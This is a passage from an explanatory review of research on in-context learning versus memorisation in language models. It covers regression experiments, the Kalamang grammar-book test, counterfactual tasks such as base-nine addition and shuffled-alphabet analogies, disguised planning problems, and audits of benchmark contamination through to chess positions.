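exp( −Σ<sub>*j*</sub> (*y*<sub>*j*</sub> − **w**<sub>*i*</sub> · **x**<sub>*j*</sub>)² / 2*σ*² ),

where *σ*² is the variance of the noise. Training tasks that fit the examples well count heavily and the rest hardly count. The ideal learner makes no such assumption. It uses ridge regression, a version of least squares that allows for noise:

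**w** = (X<sup>T</sup>X + *σ*²I)<sup>−1</sup> X<sup>T</sup>**y**,

where X holds the example inputs, **y** holds their answers and I is the identity matrix.

A case with a single coefficient shows the difference. Suppose training included only the coefficients 1 and 3, *σ*² is 0.25, and the prompt has ten examples, each with input 1 and answer 2.4. The recogniser selects 3, the nearer of the two training coefficients, and more such examples only increase the probability it assigns to 3. The learner calculates 24 / (10 + 0.25), or about 2.34, and its estimate gets closer to 2.4 with each further example.

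Networks trained on up to about 64 tasks behaved like the recogniser, doing very well on those tasks and badly on new ones. As the number of training tasks increased, the networks' answers moved towards ridge regression. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, further training on the same tasks brought the network closer to the recogniser, while above it, further training brought the network closer to the learner. Training rewards success on the training tasks alone, and the recogniser is the best possible method for those, so networks above the threshold could solve new tasks because they had not fully optimised what their training rewarded.

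These experiments are the clearest evidence that a transformer can learn a new task from a prompt, and that whether it does depends on the variety of its training tasks. They are weaker evidence about language models, because every task was a linear function and only the coefficients were new. Raventós and colleagues also found that larger networks needed more training tasks to cross the threshold, whereas in the label experiments larger models learned better.

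### A language from one grammar book

Translating a language absent from the training text is a more natural test. Kalamang, spoken in Indonesian New Guinea, has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web, but a linguist has described it in a grammar of about 500 pages. In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues used this grammar to build a test called Machine Translation from One Book. *Cartridges* (2025) lists the test's materials as the grammar, a word list with English descriptions and 375 sentences in both languages. The model receives some or all of these in its prompt and translates new sentences in either direction. Tanzer and colleagues concluded that language models could learn to translate Kalamang this way, and compared them with a person who had worked from the same book.

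The test became widely known in 2024, when Google released Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in the entire book at once. Slator's *Google AI Chief Touts Ultra Low Resource Machine Translation* quotes Jeff Dean, who headed Google's AI work, highlighting "In context language learning from a single grammar book!" Slator compared the conclusions to the claims of human parity common in machine translation news.

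Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, found the comparison with a human translator weak. The translator could learn from the test sentences while translating them. Google had asked the same person, who was not fluent in Kalamang, to rate Gemini's translations alongside their own. The test also had only 50 short, easy sentences in each direction.

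Their main objection was about which part of the grammar book the models had learned from. The book contains explanations, such as where the object goes in a sentence, and more than a thousand translated examples. Aycock and colleagues gave each part separately to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller version of the model. The table shows its scores on chrF++, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches the words and runs of letters in a reference translation.

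| Material in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Word list | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| The book's explanations | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| The book's translated examples | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Book's sentence pairs, word list and 400 more pairs | 40.7 | 46.6 |
| Whole book, word list and 400 more pairs | 43.7 | 46.1 |

The explanations make up about four-fifths of the book's text, yet on their own they helped less than a word list. Adding them to the translated examples made no difference to translation into English and raised the score for translation into Kalamang by 3.6 points. Aycock and colleagues traced even that gain to vocabulary. Across all their prompts, the score closely followed the share of the test sentences' words that appeared in the prompt. Setting out the examples more clearly, with a word-by-word analysis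 of each sentence, brought the score into Kalamang to within 0.7 points of the score with the whole book. A small translation model trained on the same sentence pairs did equally well into Kalamang, scoring 34.2, but worse into English.

Grammatical information helped somewhat with other tasks. When Gemini had to tell a genuine Kalamang sentence from one with its words rearranged, it did best with the translated examples plus a short summary of the language's features, such as its word order. Including the summary raised its score by up to three points. The model could therefore apply some grammatical information in the right form, but Aycock and colleagues found no evidence that it used the book's explanations to translate.

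The result narrows the claim about Gemini but does not overturn it. The rise in score from 11 to 34 must come from information in the prompt, since the model knew almost no Kalamang beforehand. But "learning a language from a grammar book" suggests reading a rule and applying it, and matching words and phrases to translated examples requires much less ability. If ordinary training on sentence pairs brings the small model to the same score, the test does not require anything like a student's use of a textbook.

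Kalamang is becoming less novel as the test circulates. *SIEVE* (2026) still uses it, but prints no sample questions, to avoid leaking them into training data. *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation* (2025) avoids the problem by enciphering Latin and French to produce languages new to every model, and by tracking which translations appear in the grammar. According to that paper, there is still no definitive answer to whether models can learn a language from a grammar book. CL-bench, a later test, supplies entirely invented knowledge in the prompt.

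### Recognition and learning inside newer models

More recent work has mostly studied how the two abilities interact, rather than which explanation is right. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) measured both abilities at successive stages of pre-training and found that they compete. The stronger the competition, the worse the model did at in-context learning overall. They also combined two small models to draw on both abilities, and together these outperformed one with more than twice as many weights.

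Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for task recognition and task learning inside Llama 3, Qwen and Yi models with 3 to 34 billion weights. They examined attention heads, the transformer components that carry information from earlier words in the prompt to later ones. They scored each head on how far its output points towards the set of possible labels, such as "positive" and "negative", and on how far it favours the correct label over the others. Most heads that scored highest on one measure did not score highest on the other. Disabling each group affected recognition and learning separately.

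They also examined induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. Many researchers had regarded these as the main mechanism of in-context learning. The strongest induction heads overlapped far more with the recognition group than with the learning group, so they seem to help mainly by narrowing the answer to the labels in the prompt. This is good evidence that recognition and learning happen in different parts of these models, at least for classification. The doubt that Pan and colleagues raised remains, because a head that connects a review with "bar" may still rely on a distinction the model learned in training.

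Descriptions of in-context learning still differ. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as task recognition, in which the examples in a prompt activate the right part of the knowledge already stored in the weights. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) distinguishes retrieving a training task from "true" in-context learning of a new one, and says both occur. The second description fits the evidence better, since recognition alone cannot explain why large models follow flipped labels or how a small network finds coefficients that were not in its training data. It is harder to say how far from its training a language model can learn in this way, because outside the regression experiments nobody has a full list of the tasks it learned in training.

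## 2023 to 2026: familiar problems altered so that memory does not help

An experimenter who lacks a full list of what a model has learned can still take a task it has certainly practised, such as addition, and change one of the rules. Nearly all the addition on the internet is in base ten, so a model that has only picked up sums and habits from it should do badly in another base, while one that has learned how addition works should do about as well as before.

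Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, turned this idea into a general method. They described a task as a function *f*<sub>*w*</sub>(*x*), where *x* is the question and *w* is the set of background conditions, such as the number base. Most tests of generalisation use new values of *x*. Wu and colleagues kept the task, changed *w*, and compared models' scores with their scores under the usual conditions. They called the changed versions counterfactual tasks.

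### Addition in base nine

In base nine, the digits run from 0 to 8 and a column carries at nine instead of ten. To add 27 and 35, we first add 7 and 5 in the right-hand column, which makes twelve. Twelve is one nine with three left over, so we write 3 and carry 1. The left-hand column is then 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, and the answer is 63. In base ten the answer is 62, which a model would also give for the base-nine problem if it used ordinary base-ten addition.

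Wu and colleagues set 1,000 two-digit sums in each of five bases and told the models to think step by step. A model might fail only because it doesn't understand what base nine is, so as an easier check they also asked for the number that comes after a given one. In base nine, for example, 30 comes after 28. The table shows GPT-4's scores in per cent.

| | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
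|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check: the next number | 98.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 100.0 |
| Sums, no examples | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| Sums, 16 worked examples | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |

GPT-4 got nearly every sum right in base 10 but fewer than 40% in base 9, although it passed the comprehension check 90% of the time. It also did better in more common bases, scoring higher in bases 8 and 16, which programmers often use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10 but rare. Wu and colleagues attributed this to memory.

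The result is less damning when the prompt includes worked examples. With 16 of them, GPT-4 got 88% of the base-nine sums right, so it could mostly follow the unfamiliar rule once shown how. But a gap of more than 11 points remained, and the gains from adding examples were levelling off.

Addition was one of 11 tasks. The next table gives GPT-4's scores on five of the others, again in per cent and with step-by-step reasoning.

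| Task | Change | Usual version | Altered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work out what a program prints | Lists are numbered from 1, not 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 |
| Judge whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap starting squares | 87.8 | 53.6 |
| Complete a trio in the card game SET | One matching rule is inverted | 100.0 | 61.0 |
| Name a given note of a famous tune | The tune is in another key | 64.3 | 44.9 |
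| Judge whether a conclusion follows | The premises contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 |

GPT-4's score on the altered chess question was close to the 50% expected from guessing. On most tasks, though, models scored above chance on the altered version, and those that did better on the usual version tended to do better on the altered one. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting are not mutually exclusive, and that these models did some of each.

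### What a lower score can mean

An altered task may simply be harder than the original. Sums in base nine have slightly more digits on average, and base eleven needs an extra digit symbol. Someone naming the fifth note of a tune in an unusual key may first recall the note in the usual key and then transpose it, which adds a step. Wu and colleagues tried to keep the difficulty equal but acknowledged that an objective measure of it may not exist.

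They did not test people. They guessed that people might also do worse on the altered tasks under time pressure, but would manage them with enough time to think. Someone who has added in base ten since childhood will find base nine awkward, but that doesn't mean they never understood addition.

The method can also make a model look more capable than it is. Some altered conditions are fairly common in training text, including drop-D, a popular alternative guitar tuning that Wu and colleagues used in a task about chords. Other changes are easy to undo. If a logic problem about dogs is changed to be about headphones, a model can swap "dogs" back in and recall the original answer. Wu and colleagues suspected that this partly explained the high scores on their altered logic problems.

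A drop in score on altered problems therefore shows that the usual score depended partly on the usual conditions. To argue that the model lacks the ability, an experimenter also needs people's scores on the same items and a way to separate the ability from the altered task's other demands. Researchers disagreed about both in a debate over analogies.

### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

In a letter-string analogy, the solver sees one string change into another and has to change a third string in the same way. If a b c d becomes a b c e, then i j k l becomes i j k m. In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported in *Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that GPT-3, given no examples in the prompt, matched or beat people on these and several other kinds of analogy. They took this as evidence that a capacity for analogy had emerged in the model.

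Damian Hodel and Jevin West objected in *Response* (2023) that GPT-3 might be reproducing its training data, so they made versions of the problems that it was less likely to have seen. These versions use a shuffled alphabet, which is given in the prompt. One such alphabet, reused in later studies, begins x y l k w b f z t n j r q a. Here w follows k, so if x y l k becomes x y l w, then t n j r becomes t n j q. A solver using the ordinary alphabet would write t n j s. Harder problems move two places along, so x y l k becomes x y l b and t n j r becomes t n j a. GPT-3 did worse on the shuffled-alphabet versions. Hodel and West also tested people, but only to confirm that the problems were sound.

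Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell, who had also worked on ConceptARC, focused on comparing the models with people. Their analogy problems used some alphabets with letters out of order and others made of non-letter symbols. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) gives the average scores from this work as 75.3% for 136 people, 48.8% for GPT-3, 35.0% for GPT-3.5 and 45.2% for GPT-4. People did about as well with the strange alphabets as with the ordinary one, while the models' scores fell sharply. Lewis and Mitchell's later paper, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), found that people outscored every GPT model at each level of complexity. The margin was wide even on the simplest problems, where the two halves of the analogy differ only in their letters.

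Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the altered problems test something besides analogy. A model must also find each letter's position in an unfamiliar list, and language models were known to be bad at counting. Webb and colleagues therefore let GPT-4 write and run code, which it used to look up the letters' positions without being told in the prompt that positions mattered. It then solved about as many problems as people did. Without code, it did significantly worse than people. In 46% of its errors, GPT-4 had applied a different but valid rule, close to the 39% for people in Lewis and Mitchell's study.

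This is good evidence that GPT-4 could often find the rule. It is weaker evidence that counting was GPT-4's only difficulty, because the two versions differed in more than access to code. Webb and colleagues told the version without code to give only its answer. The version with code could write out its reasoning, and usually did, which might have helped by itself. It was also tested on only 120 problems, compared with 600 for the other version, so a moderate difference between its performance and people's could have gone unnoticed.

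Webb and colleagues also make a wider argument about construct validity, that a test of one ability should not fail a model for lacking some other skill the task happens to need. Researchers should take the same care, they argue, when testing young children or animals. That seems fair if the question is whether a model can draw analogies at all. But Lewis and Mitchell were asking how robust the ability is, and a solver that loses it when the letters are reordered has a less general ability than one that keeps it.

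*Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) repeated the shuffled-alphabet test on five newer models, with 600 problems at each step size. The table shows the percentage solved. The human figure is from Webb and colleagues' study.

| | One place along | Two places along |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2 | 97.3 |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5 | 85.3 |
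| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3 | 62.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7 | 29.5 |
| People | | 51.5 |

People solved barely half of the harder problems, a lower score than in Lewis and Mitchell's study, which used different problems. GPT-5.4 made almost no mistakes on either the easier or the harder set. Even at its low-effort setting, it solved 89% of the easier problems.

Some models still have this difficulty. Some problems require the solver to find and replace a letter that is out of sequence. Qwen3.8-27B solved 3% of the harder version, and GLM-5.3 solved 7%.

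All the problems use the same shuffled alphabet, and the original sets have been online for years, so the test may have lost some of its novelty. But all of these models could have been trained on the problems, and their scores on the harder set still ranged from 29.5% to 97.3%, so exposure alone is unlikely to explain the differences between them.

### Planning with disguised blocks

Blocksworld, an old exercise in AI planning, can need many more steps of reasoning than letter-string problems, which need only one or two. The solver has to rearrange a stack of coloured blocks by moving one at a time. If the red block is on the blue one and the goal is the reverse, the solver lifts the red block off, puts it on the table, picks up the blue block and places it on the red one.

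Researchers renamed the task's actions and facts to find out whether models were planning or remembering similar puzzles. One version uses unrelated words, so that one object can "feast" another, and a second uses random strings of letters and digits. The rules for what each action requires and changes stay the same, so the right plan is the same sequence of moves under new names.

*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a 2024 essay, counts these results among the most compelling evidence that language models might be incapable of fully general reasoning. Larger models did better on plain Blocksworld, but even the largest scored close to zero on the disguised version. One would expect this pattern if larger models did better mainly because they had absorbed more examples of block puzzles.

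The essay also points out that the disguise is flawed because, like base nine, it makes the task harder as well as less familiar. Phrases such as "pain object" are unnatural English, and language models are best at natural English. The version with random strings would be nearly incomprehensible to a person. The essay proposes repeating the experiment with made-up wording that still reads like normal English.

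OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, in September 2024. Karthik Valmeekam, Kaya Stechly and Subbarao Kambhampati tested it that month in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*. The model solved 98% of the plain problems and 53% of the disguised ones, on which no earlier language model had reached 5%. The essay's author then added a note at the top saying that o1-preview's results "should update us significantly toward LLMs being capable of general reasoning".

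The revision was justified, because a model that only remembered block puzzles could not have solved half of the disguised ones. o1-preview still scored 45 points lower on the disguised problems than on the originals, whereas a conventional planning program would have scored the same on both, since it does not use the meanings of the names. The essay had called the failure on disguised problems the strongest evidence that larger models would not fix the weakness, but that failure lasted only a few months. The main change in that time was in how models were trained to use intermediate steps.

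### New numbers and irrelevant remarks

Changing only the names and numbers in a question keeps its difficulty about the same. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, into templates and generated many versions of each. Models' scores varied from one version to the next and fell when only the numbers changed, whereas a model that had learned the method should do equally well on every version.

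Mirzadeh and colleagues then added a remark that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In the duck problem, the remark could be that two of the eggs were smaller than usual. Janet still sells nine eggs for $18, but a model that tries to use every number would subtract the two and answer $14 for seven eggs. Such remarks lowered scores by up to 65%, and models often did subtract the irrelevant number.

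Adding an irrelevant number partly fixes a weakness of only altering the numbers, because the fixed recipe that solves every renumbered version of the duck problem fails when there is an extra number. But a pupil who has learned that every number in a school problem matters might make the same mistake, so the error shows a reliance on the conventions of such problems more than a complete lack of understanding.

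*Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made bigger changes to GSM8K, using longer numbers, decimals and base two. The score of OLMo 2, a small open model, fell from 82.0% to 25.6%. When the model was given only the equations from these problems, without the story, the same kinds of change lowered its score from 89.8% to 39.3%. Much of the loss was apparently in the calculation, so it should not all be attributed to memory.

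Li and colleagues also looked for memory more directly, which was possible because OLMo 2's training text is open to search. For a given token, meaning a word, number or piece of a word, they took the 20 candidates that the model considered most likely at that point. They then computed

score = *ρ*( *P*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>), *f*(*w*, *x*<sub>*i*</sub>) ),

where *P*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>) is the probability that the model gave to candidate *x*<sub>*i*</sub>, *f*(*w*, *x*<sub>*i*</sub>) is the number of times the candidate follows the preceding words *w* in the training text, and *ρ* is the rank correlation between the two. A score near 1 means that the model's preferences closely follow how common each continuation is.

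In one case, the model had to count how often a fruit appeared in a list and wrongly wrote "appearing 5 times". The "5" scored 0.81 for association with the words immediately before it, because "appearing 5" is a frequent phrase in the training text. Two similar scores measure associations with words in the question and with earlier parts of the answer. The immediately preceding words were the most common of the three sources of error, accounting for up to 67% of wrong tokens.

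The scores are correlations, so they cannot prove that habit caused a particular mistake. Memory often supported correct answers when the problems were in their usual form, but it was more often a source of errors when they were unusual.

Versions of the "Alice in Wonderland" problem differ very little in difficulty. Alice has some brothers and some sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, for Alice herself. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) varied only the numbers, none of them above seven. In 60 attempts at each version, GPT-4 was almost always right with one pair of numbers and almost always wrong with another.

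Nezhurina and colleagues ruled out simple explanations with control questions about the same family. In one, models had to give the total number of girls, which has the same answer as the original problem and needs the same addition. They had no trouble with it. Reasoning models such as o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did clearly better on the original problem, but their accuracy still varied widely between versions. Difficulty does not easily explain this variation, since a child who can solve the problem with three sisters can solve it with four. The results cover models from 2025 and earlier.

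### Easy questions, asked again and again

An average score hides cases where a model gets one version of a problem right and the next wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, Google, November 2026) presents a test built around this problem. Its 544 questions are easy for people. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

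The questions come in 136 families of four, each an original and three close variants. Kelly and colleagues scored 18 models in several ways. The strictest score, family pass<sup>4</sup>, gives credit for a family only if the model answers all four versions correctly on each of four tries. The five best models scored between 96% and 98% on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the strictest score. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest strict score, 92.4%. The lowest of the five was 80.5%.

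Some fall is inevitable on a measure this strict. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors at random, would get sixteen answers in a row right only 61% of the time. The best models did much better than that, so their errors must have clustered in particular families, which suggests specific weaknesses more than general unreliability. The top five models solved every family when Kelly and colleagues counted the best of four tries, so they could answer correctly in nearly every case.

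In 2023, Wu and colleagues found GPT-4 failing at two-digit addition under a changed rule. The leading models of late 2026 fail mainly at reading images, which is little evidence of whether they can reason. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with these than with questions about text and symbols. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, attributes 31% of the errors to misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, and 23% to miscounting objects.

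The exam also does not measure how often models fail at easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models, among them GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also wanted each failure to look absurd in a model that can do advanced mathematics. A test built this way is good for finding faults, but models are bound to score lower on it than on a random sample of easy questions.

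Humanity's First Exam also differs from the counterfactual tasks in that its questions have no well-known original to remember, because Kelly and colleagues wrote them from scratch. In tasks that use base nine or a shuffled alphabet, the tester hopes that the model has learned the usual version and watches what happens when that learning misleads it. The exam's questions will stay new only while they stay out of training data, so Google has published 112 of the 544 and kept the other 432 private.

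## 2024 to 2026: questions written after training or kept secret

Examiners have kept questions private, as Google does with most of Humanity's First Exam, written new versions of known tests, and replaced their questions every few months. These methods all take money and effort, and none of them controls what else a model has read.

### GSM1k, a known test rewritten

GSM8K, the set of school maths problems that includes Janet's ducks, has been public since 2021, and by mid-2024 the top models scored over 95% on it. Zhang, Da and colleagues commissioned a substitute, GSM1k, to find out how much of such scores came from leaked questions (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024). A model whose GSM8K score came partly from leaked questions should do worse on GSM1k.

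This comparison only works if the two sets are equally hard, so Zhang and colleagues put most of their effort into matching their difficulty. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems with the same number of steps and wrote a new one with that many steps, without help from a language model. Other people then solved the new problems without seeing the answers, and Zhang and colleagues removed any problem where a solver's answer differed from the writer's. They also removed problems until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K. This left 1,205 of the 2,108 problems.

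Nineteen people then tried to pick out the one new problem among five. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Another group solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones in 15 minutes, so GSM1k may be very slightly easier. Two models trained on text from before GSM8K existed did about equally well on both sets.

Newer models' scores fell by up to 8% on GSM1k. Nearly all Phi and Mistral models did worse on it, regardless of size. The strongest models of the time, including GPT-4, Gemini and Claude, showed little or no drop. Their developers might have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models might have learned school maths well enough that leaked questions no longer mattered. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have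 cleaned the data for that model alone.

Even the models with large drops could solve new problems. Phi-2 scored 6% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, but it still solved more than half of the GSM1k problems, about as many as a Llama 2 model with 25 times as many weights.

To check whether leaked questions had caused the drops, Zhang and colleagues measured how readily each model would produce the text of GSM8K's test questions. For a question of *c* characters, made up of the tokens *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub> and so on, they calculated

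(1/*c*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> log *p*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub> | all earlier tokens).

A model tends to assign higher probabilities to the tokens of a question it has seen. Models that assigned the questions higher probabilities did tend to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops even though it assigned the questions fairly low probabilities, while the Llemma models hardly dropped even though their open training data contained a few GSM8K problems. A developer can also fit a model to a test without training on its questions, by collecting practice problems that resemble them or by releasing whichever version of the model scores best.

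GSM1k took several teams of people to make, and it was bound to be useful only briefly. Zhang and colleagues kept it private but promised to publish it by June 2025, or sooner if three unrelated open models reached 95%. Testing a commercial model also meant sending the questions to the company that ran it. The researchers expected companies not to train on the questions, but withheld a few problems from all of them in case one did.

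### Questions with a date

LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, both launched in 2024, keep adding new questions. LiveBench draws on recent maths competitions, research papers and news articles. LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming contests and records when each was published, so testers can score a model only on problems that appeared after its training data ends.

The dates also help detect contamination. If a model does much better on problems from before its training cutoff than on later ones, it has probably seen some of the earlier ones. Naman Jain and colleagues, who built LiveCodeBench, found that DeepSeek's coding models did much worse on problems that the website LeetCode published from about September 2023 onwards. OpenAI's GPT models did about equally well from month to month.

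Scores can also fall because the later problems are harder, since nobody matches contest problems for difficulty the way Zhang and colleagues did with GSM1k. This makes scores from different months hard to compare unless the tester reruns every model on the same questions. The training cutoff can also be uncertain, because a developer may add newer material in post-training.

A new question may also require only an old method. A contest problem published yesterday may need an algorithm that has been in textbooks for decades. Updating a test with new questions makes it harder to memorise, but a model may still have trained on hundreds of similar problems.

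### Looking for traces of a leak

An auditor of an old public test has to look for signs that models have seen the questions, usually by searching for runs of words that appear in both the test and the training text. OpenAI looked for shared runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and of 50 characters for GPT-4. Such searches are easy to defeat. For example, a twelve-word sentence contains five runs of eight words, all of which include the sixth word, so changing that word makes an eight-word search miss the sentence.

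Reddy and Karmakar combined three methods in a 2026 audit of MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They tested six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. They could not search these models' training data, so they searched the web for 513 of the questions. They counted a question as contaminated if more than 30% of its eight-word runs appeared in the search results along with the correct answer. By this measure, 13.8% of the questions were contaminated.

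In their audit, Reddy and Karmakar estimate that contamination raised scores by about 4 percentage points, but this figure relies mostly on an assumption. They multiplied the models' accuracy by the share of contaminated questions and then by a fixed factor of 0.4 (0.74 × 0.138 × 0.4, or about 0.04). They did not compare accuracy on contaminated and clean questions.

Their second method was rewording 100 questions. When a question described its subject indirectly instead of naming it, average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 54.5%. The models may have memorised the original questions, but the indirect wording also made them work out what the subject was. The figures are inconsistent, since the paper's breakdown by subject implies an average fall of 11.5 points, not 7. GPT-4o wrote all the new versions, and its own score rose by 9 points on the plain paraphrases.

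In the third method, the auditor hides part of a question and asks the model to fill it in. Reddy and Karmakar first hid one of the wrong answers. The exact wording of a wrong answer is usually impossible to work out, so a model that reproduces it has probably seen the question. The models did so 14.2% of the time on average. This is the audit's best evidence of memorisation, although some wrong answers are predictable. Many MMLU questions, for example, ask whether each of two statements is true or false, and anyone who sees three of the four combinations can supply the fourth.

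The audit's headline figure, that 72.5% of questions showed signs of memorisation, is much weaker. It includes wrong answers that the model reproduced only in part, with at least half of the words matching, and questions in which the model correctly guessed one hidden word. Reddy and Karmakar compare its success at guessing the word with picking one at random from the whole vocabulary, but language models learn by predicting missing words and can often do so in sentences they have never seen.

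DeepSeek-R1's results probably reflect a fault in the test. The model got only 29% of the original questions right, barely better than guessing among four options, although DeepSeek had reported a score of about 91% on MMLU. It also never reproduced a hidden word or answer exactly, yet partly matched 77% of the hidden answers. The same pattern would appear if the test had collected pieces of the model's long reasoning instead of its answers, though Reddy and Karmakar attribute it to an unusual kind of memory.

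### Absent questions with familiar solutions

Searching for matching words can miss a training example that teaches the solution to a test question in different words. One task in MBPP, a set of short Python programming tasks, is to write a function that flattens a list containing other lists. The training data of Olmo 3, an open model, include a function that does this with different code and a different description. Spiesberger and colleagues count it as a semantic duplicate of the MBPP task.

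They looked for such duplicates in all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1% of its pre-training data. A program converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and Google's Gemini then judged the closest matches. Every MBPP question had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of a set of harder problems from the programming site CodeForces. These are probably underestimates, because Gemini missed some duplicates that people had identified and they did not search most of the pre-training data.

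Spiesberger and colleagues then measured how much training on duplicates of some questions helps a model answer others that have no duplicates in the training data. They split MuSR, a set of reasoning problems based on short stories such as murder mysteries, into two halves and trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of one half. Its accuracy on the other half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, about the same gain as on the half used for training. Training on texts that only resembled MuSR questions made almost no difference.

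Spiesberger and colleagues also ran a more realistic experiment with far fewer duplicates. They included four duplicates of each practised MuSR question among 10,000 training examples, based on how often duplicates of MBPP questions occur in the training data. Olmo 3 and two Qwen models trained this way scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unpractised half than the same models trained without duplicates. MuSR has no known duplicates in Olmo 3's data, so this only shows how much such a leak could raise MuSR scores.

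The effect varied between tests. Rewritten duplicates did not help with a set of logic puzzles, and one kind made the model worse at them. Duplicates of MBPP questions raised scores on another programming test from 55% to 67%, which suggests the model learned some programming. The gain on MuSR did not seem to carry over to a related detective test, but Olmo 3 scored close to chance on that test throughout, so an improvement might not have shown up.

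GSM1k's question writers deliberately imitated GSM8K, so a model that had practised thousands of similar problems would do well on both sets. Developers can produce practice problems of a known type in bulk, as some later did with grid puzzles. The small drops for the strongest models are good evidence that they had not merely memorised GSM8K's questions, but the drops cannot show how those models would do on a different kind of problem.

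### Chess positions from familiar to strange

Most of these tests treat a question as either seen or unseen. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, graded questions by how familiar they are likely to be. They used three sets of 500 chess positions:

- Known openings: positions that occur at least 1,000 times in a database of more than 2.7 million games between strong players.
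- Random play: positions reached by ten random legal moves on each side, which never occur in the database but still look somewhat like ordinary games.
- Scattered pieces: both kings and up to ten other pieces a side, placed on random squares, which produces positions that would hardly ever arise in a game.

Each model received a position as a line of text and had to give the best move. The chess engine Stockfish scored the position before and after the move, and the difference was the move's loss, in hundredths of a pawn. Pleiss and colleagues capped the loss at 1,000 and gave every illegal move that maximum. Each cell of the table shows the percentage of legal moves, then the average loss.

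| Model | Known openings | Random play | Scattered pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 37.2 / 648 | 17.6 / 893 | 4.2 / 989 |
| GPT-4o | 85.6 / 175 | 72.0 / 514 | 32.4 / 849 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 97.0 / 56 | 79.0 / 441 | 35.0 / 838 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 100.0 / 9 | 100.0 / 70 | 87.6 / 287 |

Every model got worse as the positions became less familiar. With little or no reasoning, the GPT models' legal moves in the scattered positions were no better than random ones. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 were also tested on their lowest reasoning settings. Gemini's share of illegal moves rose from 0.2% in the openings to 52% with scattered pieces, and Claude's rose from 2% to 72%. Part of Claude's rise came from a limit on answer length, but its share was still 54% when the answers that hit the limit are excluded.

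Pleiss and colleagues put more weight on the illegal moves than on the quality of play. A strange position may make it harder for anyone to find a good move, but the rules are the same in every position. A player who has really learned the rules might need longer to apply them to scattered pieces but should still follow them.

The scattered positions do make the rules harder to follow in one respect, however, because the player to move is in check in 54% of them and has to deal with that first. The same is true of only 0.4% of the openings and 3.4% of the random-play positions. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made illegal moves in 22% of the scattered positions with a check and about 1% of those without, so its remaining difficulty was mostly with noticing or answering checks. GPT-4o's illegal moves rose from 33% with random play to 52% with scattered pieces even when the player was not in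 check, so check does not explain everything. Nobody gave these positions to people, so it is unclear how often a human who saw only a line of text would overlook a check.

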